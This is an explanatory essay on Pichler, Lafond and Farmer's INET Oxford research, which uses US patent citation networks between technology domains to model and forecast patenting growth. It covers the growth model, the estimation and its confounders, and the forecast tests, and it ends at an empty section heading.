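# Predicting patent growth from the links between technologies: the work of Pichler, Lafond and Farmer at INET Oxford

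## How patents measure the growth of technologies and the links between them

Technological forecasting means estimating how fast technologies will develop, and in which fields. A simple method is to extend a technology's past trend, but because technologies borrow from each other, a forecaster might do better by also looking at the fields from which a technology takes its ideas. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020) tested this with US patents in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*. They used the citations between patents to build a network of about 650 fields, measured how fast patenting grew in each, and checked whether a field grows faster when the fields it cites are growing fast. They then built a growth model on the network and used it to forecast the number of patents, which doesn't directly measure whether technology is getting better or cheaper.

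Pichler, Lafond and Farmer all worked at the Institute for New Economic Thinking at the Oxford Martin School (INET Oxford), part of the University of Oxford. Anton Pichler was a doctoral student in mathematics. His supervisors were J. Doyne Farmer and Cameron Hepburn, according to *Anton Pichler*, his profile page at CSH Vienna, where he also held a fellowship. Farmer directs INET Oxford's programme in complexity economics. François Lafond brought a related interest to the project. In *Long-run dynamics of the US patent classification system*, Lafond and Kim (2019) studied how the US patent office sorts inventions into classes and later re-sorts them, which matters a good deal here.

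The paper is an INET Oxford working paper from March 2020. The same research forms the first part of Pichler's Oxford thesis, *Network-dependent dynamics of innovation and production* (2021); the second part covers production networks and the British economy during Covid-19. No journal seems to have published the paper. In April 2026 its entry in IDEAS, an index of economics research, listed only working-paper versions, and Lafond still cites it as a preprint in a later book chapter, *Forecasting Technological Progress*.

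The study builds on the idea that inventors mostly make new things by recombining old ones. A digital camera combines a lens, a light sensor and a memory chip, so a better sensor gives camera designers something new to work with. If invention generally works this way, a burst of activity in one field should speed up invention in the fields that use its results.

Patent records provide some support for the idea. Hyejin Youn and colleagues counted the codes that examiners attach to US patents to mark the techniques in them. Lafond and Kim report that the introduction of new codes has slowed since about 1870, while the number of new combinations of codes has stayed at about 60% of the number of patents. In *Technology networks* (2018), Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues looked for groups of patent classes that contribute to one another in closed loops, and found that classes inside such groups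 gain patents faster. In 2016, Daron Acemoglu, Ufuk Akcigit and William Kerr used a citation network of US technology fields to predict innovation. The Oxford study continues this line of work by testing whether the growth of the fields that a field cites helps predict that field's own growth.

### Patents, citations and classes

A patent gives its holder the right, for a limited number of years, to stop others from making or selling an invention. To get one, an applicant must convince a patent examiner that the invention is new. The examiner compares it with earlier patents and publications (the "prior art"), and the finished patent lists the relevant ones as references, which are the citations in the network.

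Patent citations look like the references in a scientific article, but *Mapping patent classifications* points out that examiners can add some of them, so an inventor may never have seen a patent that their own patent cites. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023), a later study that links classes through the wording of patents instead, objects that patent law and examination procedure also influence citations. A citation is therefore decent evidence that somebody judged two inventions to be related, but weaker evidence that knowledge passed from one inventor to the other. Persoon (2026), in *Can knowledge reclassification accelerate technological innovation?*, says that whether citations show such a transfer of knowledge is still debated.

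Patent offices sort patents into classes so that examiners can search through millions of them. Lafond and Kim explain that the US office's own scheme groups inventions mainly by their basic function, whatever trade uses them. Nineteenth-century officials put beer coolers and milk coolers in separate classes, but the modern scheme puts both under heat exchange. One subclass, for dispensing liquids, contains both a water pistol and a holy-water dispenser. Conversely, a classification can scatter a single technology across several seemingly unrelated classes. *Identifying technology clusters based on automated patent landscaping* makes this criticism of official classifications in general.

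Pichler and colleagues take their classes from the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which has replaced the older US scheme. CPC codes get longer as the categories get narrower. For example, the four-character code A61B covers diagnosis, surgery and identification, B25F covers multipurpose hand tools, and H02H covers emergency protective circuits. They treat each four-character class as one technology, or technological domain. As the water pistol shows, this is clearly an approximation, but specialists defined the domains, and together the domains cover every patent.

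The data run from 1836, when the US patent office resumed examining applications for novelty, to 2017, and contain 9.83 million patents and more than 91 million citations. Many patents belong to several domains. Persoon found an average of 2.14 four-digit classes per invention in a set of more than five million inventions with patent filings in the US and at least one other jurisdiction.

### Building the network

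The raw material is a list of which patent cites which, and the aim is a table of how much each domain draws on each other domain. The construction needs two matrices. The first, H, has a row and a column for every patent, and its entry H_pq is 1 if patent p cites patent q and 0 otherwise. The second, B, has a row for every patent and a column for every domain, and splits each patent evenly among its domains: a patent in one domain has a 1 there, a patent in two has 0.5 in each. The citations between domains are then

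C = BᵀHB

where Bᵀ is B with rows and columns swapped. For a single pair of domains, C_ij is a sum over all citations. Each citation from a patent p to a patent q contributes p's share in domain i multiplied by q's share in domain j.

If a patent in domains X and Y cites a patent in domain Z, the citation adds 0.5 to the link from X to Z and 0.5 to the link from Y to Z. If the cited patent also belonged to domain V, the citation would add 0.25 to each of four links. The total is one citation in both cases. If each link received a full 1 instead, the same citation would count as two in the first case and four in the second, and domains whose patents carry many codes would look better connected than they are.

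Finally, Pichler, Lafond and Farmer divide each row of C by its sum. If X makes 40 citations in a year and 10 of them go to Z, the entry for X and Z becomes 0.25. The result, W, is the technology citation network. Row i of W shows how domain i distributes its citations, including those to its own earlier patents.

Links in this network point from the citing domain to the cited one. Knowledge flows the other way, so far as citations track it, so a domain's neighbours are its sources. The links can be unequal. For example, X may send a quarter of its citations to Z while Z hardly cites X. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer used citations partly because they wanted to follow this flow of knowledge. They could also have counted how often two codes appear on the same patent, or how often patents cite two codes together, but both measures are symmetric and so don't show direction.

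Pichler, Lafond and Farmer compute a separate network for every year from 1947 on, using only the citations in that year's new patents. A domain's neighbours can therefore change as its inventors draw on different technologies.

### Does a domain grow with its neighbours?

The study measures the innovation rate of a domain by its patenting growth rate, which is the logarithm of its patent count in one year divided by its count a fixed number of years earlier:

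g = log(P_now / P_earlier)

A domain that goes from 200 patents to 220 has a growth rate of log 1.1, or about 0.095. Doubling gives 0.69 and halving gives −0.69, so a rise and the fall that reverses it add up to zero. Going from 10 patents to 20 gives the same rate as going from 10,000 to 20,000, which makes domains of different sizes comparable. The rate is noisier in very small domains, where a few patents can change it a lot.

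The neighbour growth rate (abbreviated ANNG in the paper) is the average growth of the domains that a domain cites, weighted by citation share. If three quarters of a domain's citations go to a domain growing at 0.10 and the rest go to one growing at 0.02, its neighbour growth rate is 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.08. The average excludes the domain itself, because including it would partly compare the domain's growth with itself.

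The study's first result is that domains whose neighbours are growing fast tend to grow fast themselves. This correlation holds for growth over 1, 5 and 10 years, and is stronger over the longer spans and in the later decades. It was close to zero when the calculation was repeated on 1,000 randomised networks.

The randomisation tests whether the correlation merely reflects rises and falls in patenting as a whole, caused by the economy or changes in the law. If it did, any set of neighbours would give as strong a correlation as the real one, and evidently this is not the case. A cause that acts on both a domain and its sources is harder to rule out. For example, a large public programme for electronics could raise patenting in semiconductors and circuit design in the same years, and these domains presumably cite each other a lot. Because the two growth rates cover the same period, the correlation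 alone cannot distinguish such a shared cause from knowledge flowing from one domain to the other.

The pattern over time also has more than one possible explanation. The 10-year correlation may be stronger than the 1-year one because knowledge takes years to spread. But longer spans also average out the noise in yearly counts, which would strengthen the correlation even if knowledge spread at once. The stronger correlation in later decades may mean that technologies have become more dependent on each other; Napolitano and colleagues found that the self-feeding structure among technologies had grown to include most classes. Or it may only reflect better measurement, since the later networks are built from more patents and citations.

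### Shared patents and chance links

Patents with two classes cause a more awkward problem. Splitting citations into shares keeps the number of citations right, but a patent filed in both X and Y still adds one to the patent count of each domain. If many patents belong to both, X and Y will grow together simply because the same patents are counted in each.

Patents classified in both X and Y can also create the link between the two domains. When one such patent cites another, the formula assigns 0.25 to each of the four possible links, including those from X to Y and from Y to X. The same patents then link the domains and make their growth move together, even if no knowledge has passed between two separate fields. Comparison with randomised networks can't rule this out, because shuffling the links destroys this pattern along with any genuine one. Patents have more than two classes on average,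 so the overlap is too common to ignore.

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer respond by checking their results on the older US classification, where each patent has one main class. According to Lafond and Kim, examiners classify a patent's claims, which state exactly what it protects, and the patent takes its main class from the most comprehensive claim. No patent can then be counted in two classes, so this is the right check for double counting. It does less to address technologies that are scattered across classes. If examiners have spread the patents of one technology over three main classes, those classes will probably cite each other and grow together because they are parts of the same technology. Whether to call that a link between technologies is partly a matter of definition.

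Citation counts can misrepresent the links between technologies, because domains with more patents tend to receive more citations. If inventors picked the patents they cite at random, a domain with 50,000 patents would still receive far more citations than one with 500, and the network would contain many links to large domains that reflect only their size. Age also distorts the counts, because inventors have had little time to cite recent patents.

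Pichler and colleagues remove such links with a filter from Jeff Alstott and colleagues, which compares the number of citations between two domains with the number expected by chance. For a given year, they take all citations between different domains in which the cited patent has a given age, such as three years. The expected number is what would result if the cited patents were randomly reshuffled among the citing ones, with every domain still making and receiving as many citations as before. Reshuffling every year's citations many times would take a lot of computing, so they use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement and gives nearly the same answer.

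Suppose there are 1,000 such citations, domain i makes 50 of them and domain j receives 100. The number of citations from i to j expected by chance is 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5, with a standard deviation of about 2.1. The authors add up the expected numbers over all ages of cited patents, subtract the total from the actual number of citations and divide by the standard deviation. They delete every link that scores below 2, which makes the networks much sparser. If the age group in the example were the only one, a link with 9 citations would score 1.9 and be deleted, while one with 10 would score 2.4 and be kept.

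This seems a reasonable way to handle size, but the cut-off works oddly for small domains. If chance predicts only a tenth of a citation between two of them, a single actual citation scores nearly 3 and passes the cut-off. With some 420,000 possible links among 650 domains, a fair number of these stray links probably remain, and they matter most for small domains, which have few other citations to outweigh them.

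### Past patents in today's classes

The classes also change. Lafond and Kim studied the history of the older US scheme and found that the office has constantly created, abolished, merged and split classes, with a net gain of about two and a half per year. Whenever it redraws a class, it reclassifies the older patents affected, so that examiners can search all patents under one consistent scheme. 40% of the patents it granted in 1976 are now in a different main class from the one they started in.

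The US patent office, for example, created a class for nanotechnology in October 2004 and applied it to older patents as well, so the first "nanotechnology patent" in Lafond and Kim's data dates from 1975. Researchers can now plot nanotechnology patents through the 1980s using a class that did not exist then. Lafond and Kim compare using present classes for old patents to "looking at the past with today's glasses".

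The Oxford study uses today's patent classification throughout. In October 2010, the patent offices announced the joint scheme that became the CPC, so every earlier patent in the data, going back to 1836, received its CPC code retrospectively. The count for a domain in 1950 is the number of 1950 patents that specialists now place in that domain.

Applying present-day domains to older patents gives each domain the same meaning in 1950 and 2010, so its growth rate does not jump because an official split a class. But patent offices tend to create a class after a field has attracted enough inventors to need one, so the list of present-day domains already contains some information about which fields grew quickly.

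Hindsight also affects the measured links between technologies. Persoon gives the example of a protective face mask, patented in the US in 1987. The CPC at first listed it only under protective garments, but a 2016 version also lists it as a device for influencing the respiratory system. A researcher who uses the newer version therefore counts one more respiratory patent in 1987 than one who uses the older version, and the citations made by the mask patent now count partly as citations by the respiratory domain.

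Cases like this are common. Persoon found that 4-digit classes gained patents through reclassification in proportion to their size, at roughly 5%, between the 2019 and 2023 editions of the data. Recent patents change class most often, usually by gaining codes. The number of classifications in each edition therefore seems to peak some years before the data end and then fall, but later editions do not show the fall for those years. Growth measured over the last few years of such a dataset may be distorted because examiners are still adding patents to the domains.

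Pichler and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and cite Lafond's work with Kim on it. They use a fixed set of domains from the latest classification, and note that this leaves the emergence of breakthrough technologies out of the analysis. A network built in 1990 with that year's classes would have had some different domains and many different links.

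## A model in which technologies grow on each other's knowledge

The correlation between a domain's growth and its neighbours' growth leaves open how much faster the domain would grow if its neighbours sped up. To estimate this, Pichler and colleagues need a model. Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with an equation in which researchers produce new knowledge from their own effort and from what people already know. The Oxford version lets each domain draw on the knowledge of every domain it cites:

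new knowledge in domain i = A_i × R_i^α × K_1^(βW_i1) × K_2^(βW_i2) × … × K_N^(βW_iN)

- A_i is the productivity of research in domain i.
- R_i is the research effort in the domain, for example its number of researchers, and α measures how strongly output responds to it. With α = 0.5, four times the effort produces twice as much new knowledge.
- K_j is the stock of knowledge that domain j has built up so far.
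- W_ij is the share of domain i's citations that go to domain j, taken from the technology citation network.
- β is the network parameter. It measures how strongly new knowledge depends on the existing knowledge of the domain and its neighbours.

If β is 0.5 and half of domain i's citations go to domain j, the exponent on j's knowledge is 0.25, and doubling that knowledge raises i's output by about 19%. A domain that i never cites has an exponent of zero, so its knowledge does not affect i's output. The product also includes domain i itself, because inventors cite earlier patents in their own field.

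### From knowledge stocks to growth rates

Suppose that every domain has settled into a steady state, in which its stock of knowledge grows at a constant rate g_i. Its output of new knowledge must then grow at that rate too, since otherwise the stock would speed up or slow down. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, each multiplied by its exponent. If productivity is constant and research effort grows at the rate λ_i, this gives

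g_i = αλ_i + β(W_i1 g_1 + W_i2 g_2 + … + W_iN g_N)

A domain's growth therefore has two parts. One comes from the growth of its own research, and the other is β times the average growth of the domains it cites, including itself. Each domain's growth rate appears in the equations of the domains that cite it, so all the equations need solving together. In matrix form, the solution is

g* = αLλ, where L = (I − βW)⁻¹

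Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. When research growth in domain j rises by one percentage point, domain i's long-run growth rises by αL_ij percentage points.

It may help to write L as a sum:

L = I + βW + β²W² + β³W³ + …

The term I stands for a domain's own research, βW for the research of the domains it cites, and β²W² for the research of the domains that those domains cite. If β is below 1, each further step counts for less. At or above 1, the sum grows without limit, and above 1, growth would reinforce itself and keep accelerating.

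In a growth model without links, each domain builds only on its own knowledge, so W = I and domain i grows at αλ_i/(1 − β) whatever happens in other domains. In both models, if research effort stops growing, knowledge still accumulates, but its percentage growth rate falls toward zero, even in domains with many researchers.

Pichler and colleagues illustrate the difference with two technologies. They set α and β to 0.5 and let research effort grow by 2% a year in one technology and 5% in the other. When the technologies are linked, each makes half of its citations to itself and half to the other. They then double the first technology's research growth, to 4%.

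| | Research growth | Growth without links | Growth with links |
|---|---|---|---|
| First technology | 2% | 2% | 2.75% |
| Second technology | 5% | 5% | 4.25% |
| First technology, after the increase | 4% | 4% | 4.25% |
| Second technology, after the increase | 5% | 5% | 4.75% |

With links, the second technology gains half a percentage point although its own research has not changed. The first gains 1.5 points instead of the 2 it would have gained without links. The links in this example spread growth between the two technologies without changing their average, which is 3.5% before the increase and 4.5% after it, with or without links. In a real network the average can change, because research in a domain that many others cite helps more of them.

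### Estimating the network parameter

Nobody can observe a stock of knowledge directly, and a yearly patent count at best measures what inventors have added to it. In the steady state, the stock and the yearly additions grow at the same rate, so Pichler and colleagues use the patenting growth rate for both. Outside the steady state, the two rates can differ a lot. If a domain with 1,000 patents adds 100 in a year after adding 50 the year before, its log patenting growth rate is 0.69, but its stock has grown by only 10%.

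Pichler and colleagues don't have data on research effort either, so in place of αλ_i they estimate a single constant for each domain from its patenting. This treats research effort in the domain as growing at a steady rate from 1947 to 2017, which is a strong assumption for, say, semiconductors. It also means that they can't separate α from λ.

They estimate β by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed growth rates most probable. An ordinary regression of each domain's growth on its neighbours' growth would give a biased estimate, because the domain also influences its neighbours. The likelihood calculation allows for this by treating all the growth rates in a period as a joint solution of the equations, plus random disturbances that are independent across domains.

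The estimates of β are 0.85 for 1-year growth, 0.93 for 5-year growth and 0.94 for 10-year growth. They are based on 43,651, 8,734 and 4,348 observations respectively, or roughly 620 domains over 70 single years, 14 five-year periods and 7 ten-year periods. All three are highly statistically significant, although the 10-year estimate has only about seven observations per domain, which is not many for estimating a separate constant for each domain.

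If research growth rises by the same amount in every domain, the model multiplies the rise by 1/(1 − β), then applies the factor α. The multiplier is about 7 at β = 0.85 and about 17 at β = 0.94. At β = 0.94, about half of the multiplier comes from chains of eleven or more citation steps.

The full effect would also take a very long time to arrive. When all domains grow at the same rate, the gap between actual growth and the steady state closes at a yearly rate of (1 − β) times the growth rate. At 5% growth, covering half the distance after a small change would take about 90 years with β = 0.85 and about 230 years with β = 0.94, so little of the factor of 17 would appear within a lifetime. The estimation assumes that hundreds of domains were in a steady state during the 70 years of data, which is doubtful if adjustment is this slow. A single domain that is out of line with its neighbours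 would adjust faster, but would probably take a decade or more.

Pichler and colleagues take the high β as a sign of how important the existing technology network is for future innovation. This interpretation needs some care, because β covers a domain's own knowledge as well as its neighbours'. The multiplier 1/(1 − β) would be the same if every domain cited only itself. The network determines which domains' knowledge matters to which, and the model takes those proportions from citation shares without testing them separately.

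### Shared causes and mutual influence

β could also be high without any knowledge passing between domains. The model's main equation has no year effects, which are terms that would absorb a rise or fall in patenting across all domains in a given year. If the patent office clears a backlog, for example, the number of new patents may jump in almost every domain. The study seems to date patents by year of issue, so such a jump would enter its growth rates. The estimation treats disturbances in different domains as independent, so a shared rise looks like influence from neighbouring domains and raises the estimate of β.

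The effect can be large, even if domains have no influence on each other.Ukely growth in this example consists of a common swing with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and separate noise in each domain with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging over 25 equally weighted neighbours reduces the noise to 4 points but leaves the common swing unchanged. An ordinary regression of a domain's growth on its neighbours' growth would then give a coefficient of 100/(100 + 16), or about 0.86. Maximum likelihood wouldn't give exactly this number, but the bias should be in the same direction. Ten-year growth contains relatively less noise from yearly counts, which would move the coefficient closer to 1. The reported estimates of β also rise with the length of the period.

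The correlations between domains and their neighbours partly address this objection. Pichler and colleagues calculate them across domains within the same period, so adding 10 points to every domain's growth would not change them. This supports the existence of a pattern, but gives little support for the estimated size of β, which comes from the equation without year effects.

It also doesn't deal with causes that affect some groups of related domains more than others, such as the public programme for electronics imagined earlier. The model assumes that research effort in each domain grows at a constant rate, so the estimation can't record such a programme as a surge in research. It would instead attribute at least part of the joint boom to knowledge flowing between the domains. Demand for mobile phones, for example, could have the same effect if it encouraged invention in batteries, screens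 and radio circuits together.

There is some evidence that demand isn't the whole explanation. Hötte (2021) studied 307 US manufacturing industries between 1977 and 2012, and separated buying and selling links from patent citation links to distinguish growth that starts with customers from growth that starts with new technology. She found support for the effect of technology, with innovation in upstream industries driving market growth downstream. But industries are much broader than patent domains, and a shared research budget could still affect several of them at once.

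A quite different model has the same problem. In *Modeling Innovation Ecosystem Dynamics through Interacting Reinforced Bernoulli Processes*, Aletti, Crimaldi and colleagues model, for each of eight broad fields such as chemistry or electricity, the chance that the next patent will be a success in that field. They count a patent as a success in a field if the number of citations it receives from that field's patents within five years is more than 80% of the highest number for any patent from the same year and source field. In the model, the chance of success in a field rises with past successes there and in the other fields.

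Using about five million US patents, Aletti and colleagues found that successes accumulate at about the same pace in all eight fields. When the number of patents doubles, the number of successes grows by only about 61%. Interaction between the fields would produce a common pace, but they point out that broader common factors could too. The definition of success may also contribute, although they argue that comparing patents within their own year and field does not impose the pattern. The record tends to be higher in a larger group, so a smaller share of patents will come close to it, whatever the field.

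They also estimate the strength of the interaction at 0.643, on a scale from 0, where only a field's own successes matter, to 1, where successes in all fields count equally. A significance test rejects values of 0.75 and above, but it is valid only for values above 0.5, so it can't rule out that the fields develop independently.

Even if knowledge does flow between domains, it is hard to say which one influenced the other, because a domain's growth also feeds back to it through its neighbours. In the two-technology example, doubling the first technology's research growth would raise its growth from 2.75% to about 4.08% if the second technology's growth stayed fixed. The remaining rise to 4.25% occurs because the first technology's progress speeds up the second, which in turn speeds up the first. The likelihood calculation handles this feedback correctly if the equations are right. But it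 compares growth in the same period, so if two domains that cite each other both take off in the 1990s, β does not show which of them led.

### How much remains after controls

The 2025 journal version of *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, by Andrea Fronzetti Colladon, Barbara Guardabascio and Francesco Venturini, accounts for more of these problems. They assign 6.5 million US patents to 128 classes, broader than the Oxford domains, and link the classes both by citations and by the similarity of the words in patent abstracts. They date patents by application, which reduces the effect of delays at the patent office. They express every variable as a deviation from its average for the year, which removes swings common to all classes.

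With those swings removed, a class produces about 0.12% more patents in the long run when the classes it cites produce 1% more. A high β implies a much larger effect. With β = 0.9, an Oxford domain that makes 40% of its citations to itself would grow about 0.84 percentage points faster for each extra point of growth in its neighbours. The two set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, and text links may capture influences that citations miss. When Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini include both kinds of link and weight patents by the citations they later receive, a 1% increase has an effect of 0.11% through citation links and 0.54% through text links.

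They then let each class react more or less strongly to common movements, as electronics and textiles might to a recession. The effects fall to 0.03 for citation links and 0.22 for text links but remain statistically significant, so broad shared causes apparently account for much, but not all, of the original effect. A shock confined to a few related classes could still look like a spillover, because it would barely change averages over 128 classes.

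A separate check adds controls for the number of patents a class has already accumulated, its inventors per firm and its number of applicants. The effect of neighbours drops to 0.01 for citation links and 0.12 for text links, while a 1% larger stock of the class's own patents goes with 0.88% more new ones. Most of the dependence on existing knowledge in the Oxford model might therefore be dependence on a domain's own knowledge. But controlling for accumulated patents may understate the effect of neighbours, since some of those patents may have resulted from the neighbours' earlier influence.

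*A new mapping of technological interdependence* also separates the inventiveness of a class's neighbours from the strength of its links and its position in the network. Its measure of position combines several indicators, including how many links a class has and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Position turns out to matter about as much as the neighbours' inventiveness. The Oxford model cannot capture this effect, because each domain's citation shares add up to 1. If the average growth of their sources is the same, a domain that draws on fifty others gets no advantage over one that draws on three.

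Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini found the year in which each class's neighbours had their biggest rise in innovation, then followed the class's own output for the next ten years. Over 1976 to 2021 as a whole, they found no systematic response. From 1995 on, output rose within five years of a jump in neighbours' innovation, and then the effect faded. The effect of stronger network links took more than five years to appear but lasted longer. Only four of the 128 classes had their peak in the same year, so a single economy-wide shock is an unlikely explanation. These results use text links. When the researchers repeated the exercise with citation links, the kind in the Oxford network, they found no appreciable response. The exercise is the most direct test here of whether neighbours' innovation comes first, though its broad classes may hide flows between narrower technologies.

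## How well the network forecasts patent counts

Economists had used networks of technologies to predict innovation before the Oxford study. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation network*, measured how US technology fields cited one another between 1975 and 1994, and used the pattern to predict patenting from 1995 to 2004. For each pair of fields, they calculated how many citations one field made per patent in the other, separately for each of the first ten years after the cited patent. Suppose coatings patents typically made 2 citations for every 100 seven-year-old patents in another field. If that field produced 5,000 patents in 1990, those patents would add 100 to the expected number of coatings patents in 1997. A field's expected patenting for a given year is the sum of these contributions over all other fields and patent ages.

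Pichler, Lafond and Farmer give the example of coatings and nuclear and X-ray technology, two fields in which inventors patented at similar rates in 1975–1984. About a quarter of the nuclear and X-ray field's outside citations went to electrical measuring and testing, while a similar share of those from coatings went to a group of miscellaneous chemicals. Over the next decade, patenting grew substantially faster in these chemicals than in electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, coatings grew twice as much as nuclear and X-ray technology.

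Across 36 broad fields, expected patenting accounted for 55% of the variation in actual patenting. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that this figure may overstate the network's importance, because large fields tend to stay large and patenting sometimes rises or falls in all fields together. After they removed each field's average and each year's average, the share fell to 14%.

Taalbi (2018), in *Evolution and structure of technological systems*, studied innovations instead of patents. The data come from 15 Swedish trade journals and cover 3,685 significantly improved products that reached the market between 1970 and 2013. Each product links the industry that supplied it to the industries that use it. Taalbi predicted an industry's innovations over five years from those of linked industries in the previous five. The predictions explained 30% of the variation across 44 industries and 21% of the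 variation within industries, though the second figure includes swings common to all of them. Links to users mattered as well as links to suppliers, perhaps because inventors respond to their customers' problems. Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a field's sources played the central role.

### Why growth is harder to predict

Pichler and colleagues point out that patent levels are easy to predict because they persist. A domain with 10,000 patents this year will probably have roughly 10,000 next year, so this year's count is a good forecast even without the network. Predicting whether the 10,000 will become 9,500 or 10,500 is much harder.

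The same problem affects a European study that uses the Oxford method of building the network. In *Evolving the Knowledge Space*, Buarque (2020) repeated the Acemoglu exercise on about 1.4 million European patent applications and found that predicted and actual patent volumes for 2005–2014 were positively related. But Buarque also found that classes with more patents received disproportionately many citations, so a citation network contains a lot of information about how many patents each class has.

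A robustness check by Acemoglu and colleagues shows how much it matters whether a regression explains the level of patenting or its growth. Using 353 narrower classes, they related patenting in 1995–2004 to expected patenting and to each class's patents in the previous decade. A 10% increase in expected patenting went with about 3.5% more actual patents. When they fixed the coefficient on the previous decade's patents at one, so that the regression explained only growth between the two decades, the effect dropped to about 1% but was still statistically significant. In the main version, nearly all of the effect came from the ten classes that each class cited most, and the results depended on keeping at least some computer and communications fields in the data.

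These figures also measure how well a regression fits the years used to estimate it. Acemoglu and colleagues fixed the network in advance, but estimated the strength of its effect from the same 1995–2004 patents they wanted to explain. Pichler and colleagues took on the harder task of estimating everything on data up to 2002 and then forecasting later years.

### The forecasting test

All the forecasts start from 2002 and cover each year from 2003 to 2017. Pichler and colleagues first fitted different versions of their models to data from 1948 to 1987 and compared how well each predicted 1988 to 2002. They then re-estimated the best versions on all the data up to 2002. They fitted the network model separately for each horizon from 1 to 15 years, because domains depend on each other more strongly over longer periods. There is little data for fitting the long horizons, since 1947 to 2002 contains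 only three non-overlapping 15-year periods.

The benchmark is an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, which predicts a series from its own past:

g_t = ν + φ_1 g_(t−1) + … + φ_p g_(t−p) + ψ_1 u_(t−1) + … + ψ_q u_(t−q) + u_t

Here g_t is the domain's growth in year t, ν is a constant, and each u is the part of a year's growth that the model did not predict. The φ terms let fast growth carry over into later years, and the ψ terms adjust the forecast for recent prediction errors. When p and q are both zero, the model predicts the domain's average past growth. Pichler and colleagues tried every combination of p and q from 0 to 5 and kept the best of the 36 for each domain.

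An ARIMA model is a reasonable benchmark for the network model, since Pichler and colleagues report in the thesis version of the work that simple time series models already forecast patents fairly well. Both models start from the domain's actual patent count in 2002, so neither gains anything from large domains staying large, and all of the error comes from predicting growth.

Choosing among 36 versions separately for each domain may have weakened the benchmark, though. Each choice depends on just 15 years of one domain's history, so a version can perform best by luck and then do badly after 2002. Pichler and colleagues made only one such choice for the network model, for all domains together.

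### Two kinds of forecast

The conditional forecast predicts a domain's growth from the growth that its neighbours actually went on to have:

ĝ_i = [a_i + β × (sum of W_ij g_j over all other domains j)] / (1 − βW_ii)

Here the constant a_i stands in for the growth of domain i's own research, W_ij is the citation share from the growth model, and g_j is domain j's actual growth after 2002. Dividing by 1 − βW_ii accounts for the domain's use of its own earlier knowledge.

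Suppose β is 0.9, 40% of a domain's citations go to itself, its a_i is 0.02 over five years, and its neighbours grow by 0.20. The sum over other domains is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12, and the forecast is (0.02 + 0.9 × 0.12) / 0.64 = 0.20. A domain with 500 patents in 2002 would have about 611 in 2007.

The unconditional forecast uses only data available in 2002. It combines the constants of all domains through the network:

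ĝ = (I + βW + β²W² + β³W³)a

This is the growth model's sum for the matrix L, cut off after three citation steps. Pichler and colleagues stopped there because β is close to 1, which makes the variance of the full model very large. A shorter sum approximates the model less accurately but has lower variance, and three steps gave the lowest median error for 1988–2002.

### The results

Pichler and colleagues compare the forecasts by predictability gain, which is the ARIMA model's absolute percentage error minus the network model's. If the ARIMA model predicted 1,600 patents in a given year for a domain that had 1,000, and the network model predicted 1,300, the errors are 60% and 30%, so the gain is 30 percentage points.

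In this example the network model halves the error. Forecasts of 3,300 and 3,000 would also give a gain of 30 percentage points, but would cut the error by only 13%, from 230% to 200%. The average gains of "28%" and "20%" in the paper's abstract are differences in percentage points, not percentage cuts in error, so the relative improvement depends on how large the ARIMA errors were.

| | Conditional forecast | Unconditional forecast |
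|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 28 points | about 20 points |
| Domains with a positive average gain | 86% | 63% |
| Domains with a positive median gain | 84% | 62% |
| Domains with a significantly positive gain | 69% | 41% |
| Domains with a significantly negative gain | 6% | 18% |

The conditional forecasts gain only about 3 points in the first year, but the average gain rises to about 63 points in 2009. The unconditional forecasts beat the ARIMA models on average in every year, but they do worse in more than a third of domains, so someone interested in a single technology couldn't count on an improvement.

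A few domains may also have a large effect on the averages. Suppose a small domain has 20 patents, and one model predicts 300 while the other predicts 40. The errors are 1,400% and 100%, so the gain is 1,300 points. That domain alone adds 2 points to the average gain over 650 domains.

Percentage errors penalise overprediction more than underprediction. A forecast of twice the true number has an error of 100%, while a forecast of half the true number has an error of 50%, and no forecast can be more than 100% too low. Pichler and colleagues chose between versions of their models by median error because average percentage error favours forecasts that are systematically too low. But the headline gains are averages, so they favour whichever model predicts less growth.

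### Forecasting with future data

Nobody in 2002 could have made the conditional forecasts, because they require the neighbours' growth up to 2017. Pichler and colleagues acknowledge this and use the forecasts to test whether domains depend on each other. They argue that if a technology's neighbours had no influence on it, knowing their growth would not systematically improve the forecasts.

However, a gain could also come from movements that all domains share. The US patent office granted about as many patents in 2009 as in 2002, after decades of growth, and then many more in 2010. A model that continued the earlier growth would have been overshooting in most domains for seven years by 2009. The conditional forecast would have avoided much of this error because it used the neighbours' actual growth, which reflected the stall. Almost any large group of domains would have reflected it too,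 whether or not knowledge flowed between them. This probably explains part of the 63-point peak.

One could separate the two explanations by giving the ARIMA models the actual growth of total patenting after 2002, or by giving the network model the future growth of randomly chosen neighbours. If the real neighbours still produced better forecasts, the gain would reflect the particular links between technologies. The first part of the study suggests that they would do somewhat better, since shuffling the links there removed the correlations. But that result doesn't show how many of the 28 points would remain.

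### One starting year

The test covers about 650 domains and 15 forecast years, but all the forecasts start from the same point, so they share the same later history, including the stall in patenting and the recovery from 2010. A model that happened to predict slow growth would have looked accurate in hundreds of domains at once. Adding forecasts that start in 1980 or 1990 would show whether the network's advantage holds in other conditions. Two of the Oxford researchers, Farmer and Lafond, had already run historical forecasting experiments on the costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015).

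The tests for single domains also overstate significance, because they treat a domain's 15 yearly gains as independent. A forecast made in 2002 that is far too high for 2012 will usually be too high for 2013 as well. If growth surprises are independent from year to year and add up, the errors for the tenth and eleventh years have a correlation of about 0.95. Fifteen such errors contain much less information than fifteen independent ones, so the true shares of significantly better and significantly worse domains are both likely to be smaller.

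Using present-day classes also gives both models' forecasts some hindsight. The network model may benefit more because it uses the links between domains as well as their patent counts.

### What the unconditional forecast uses

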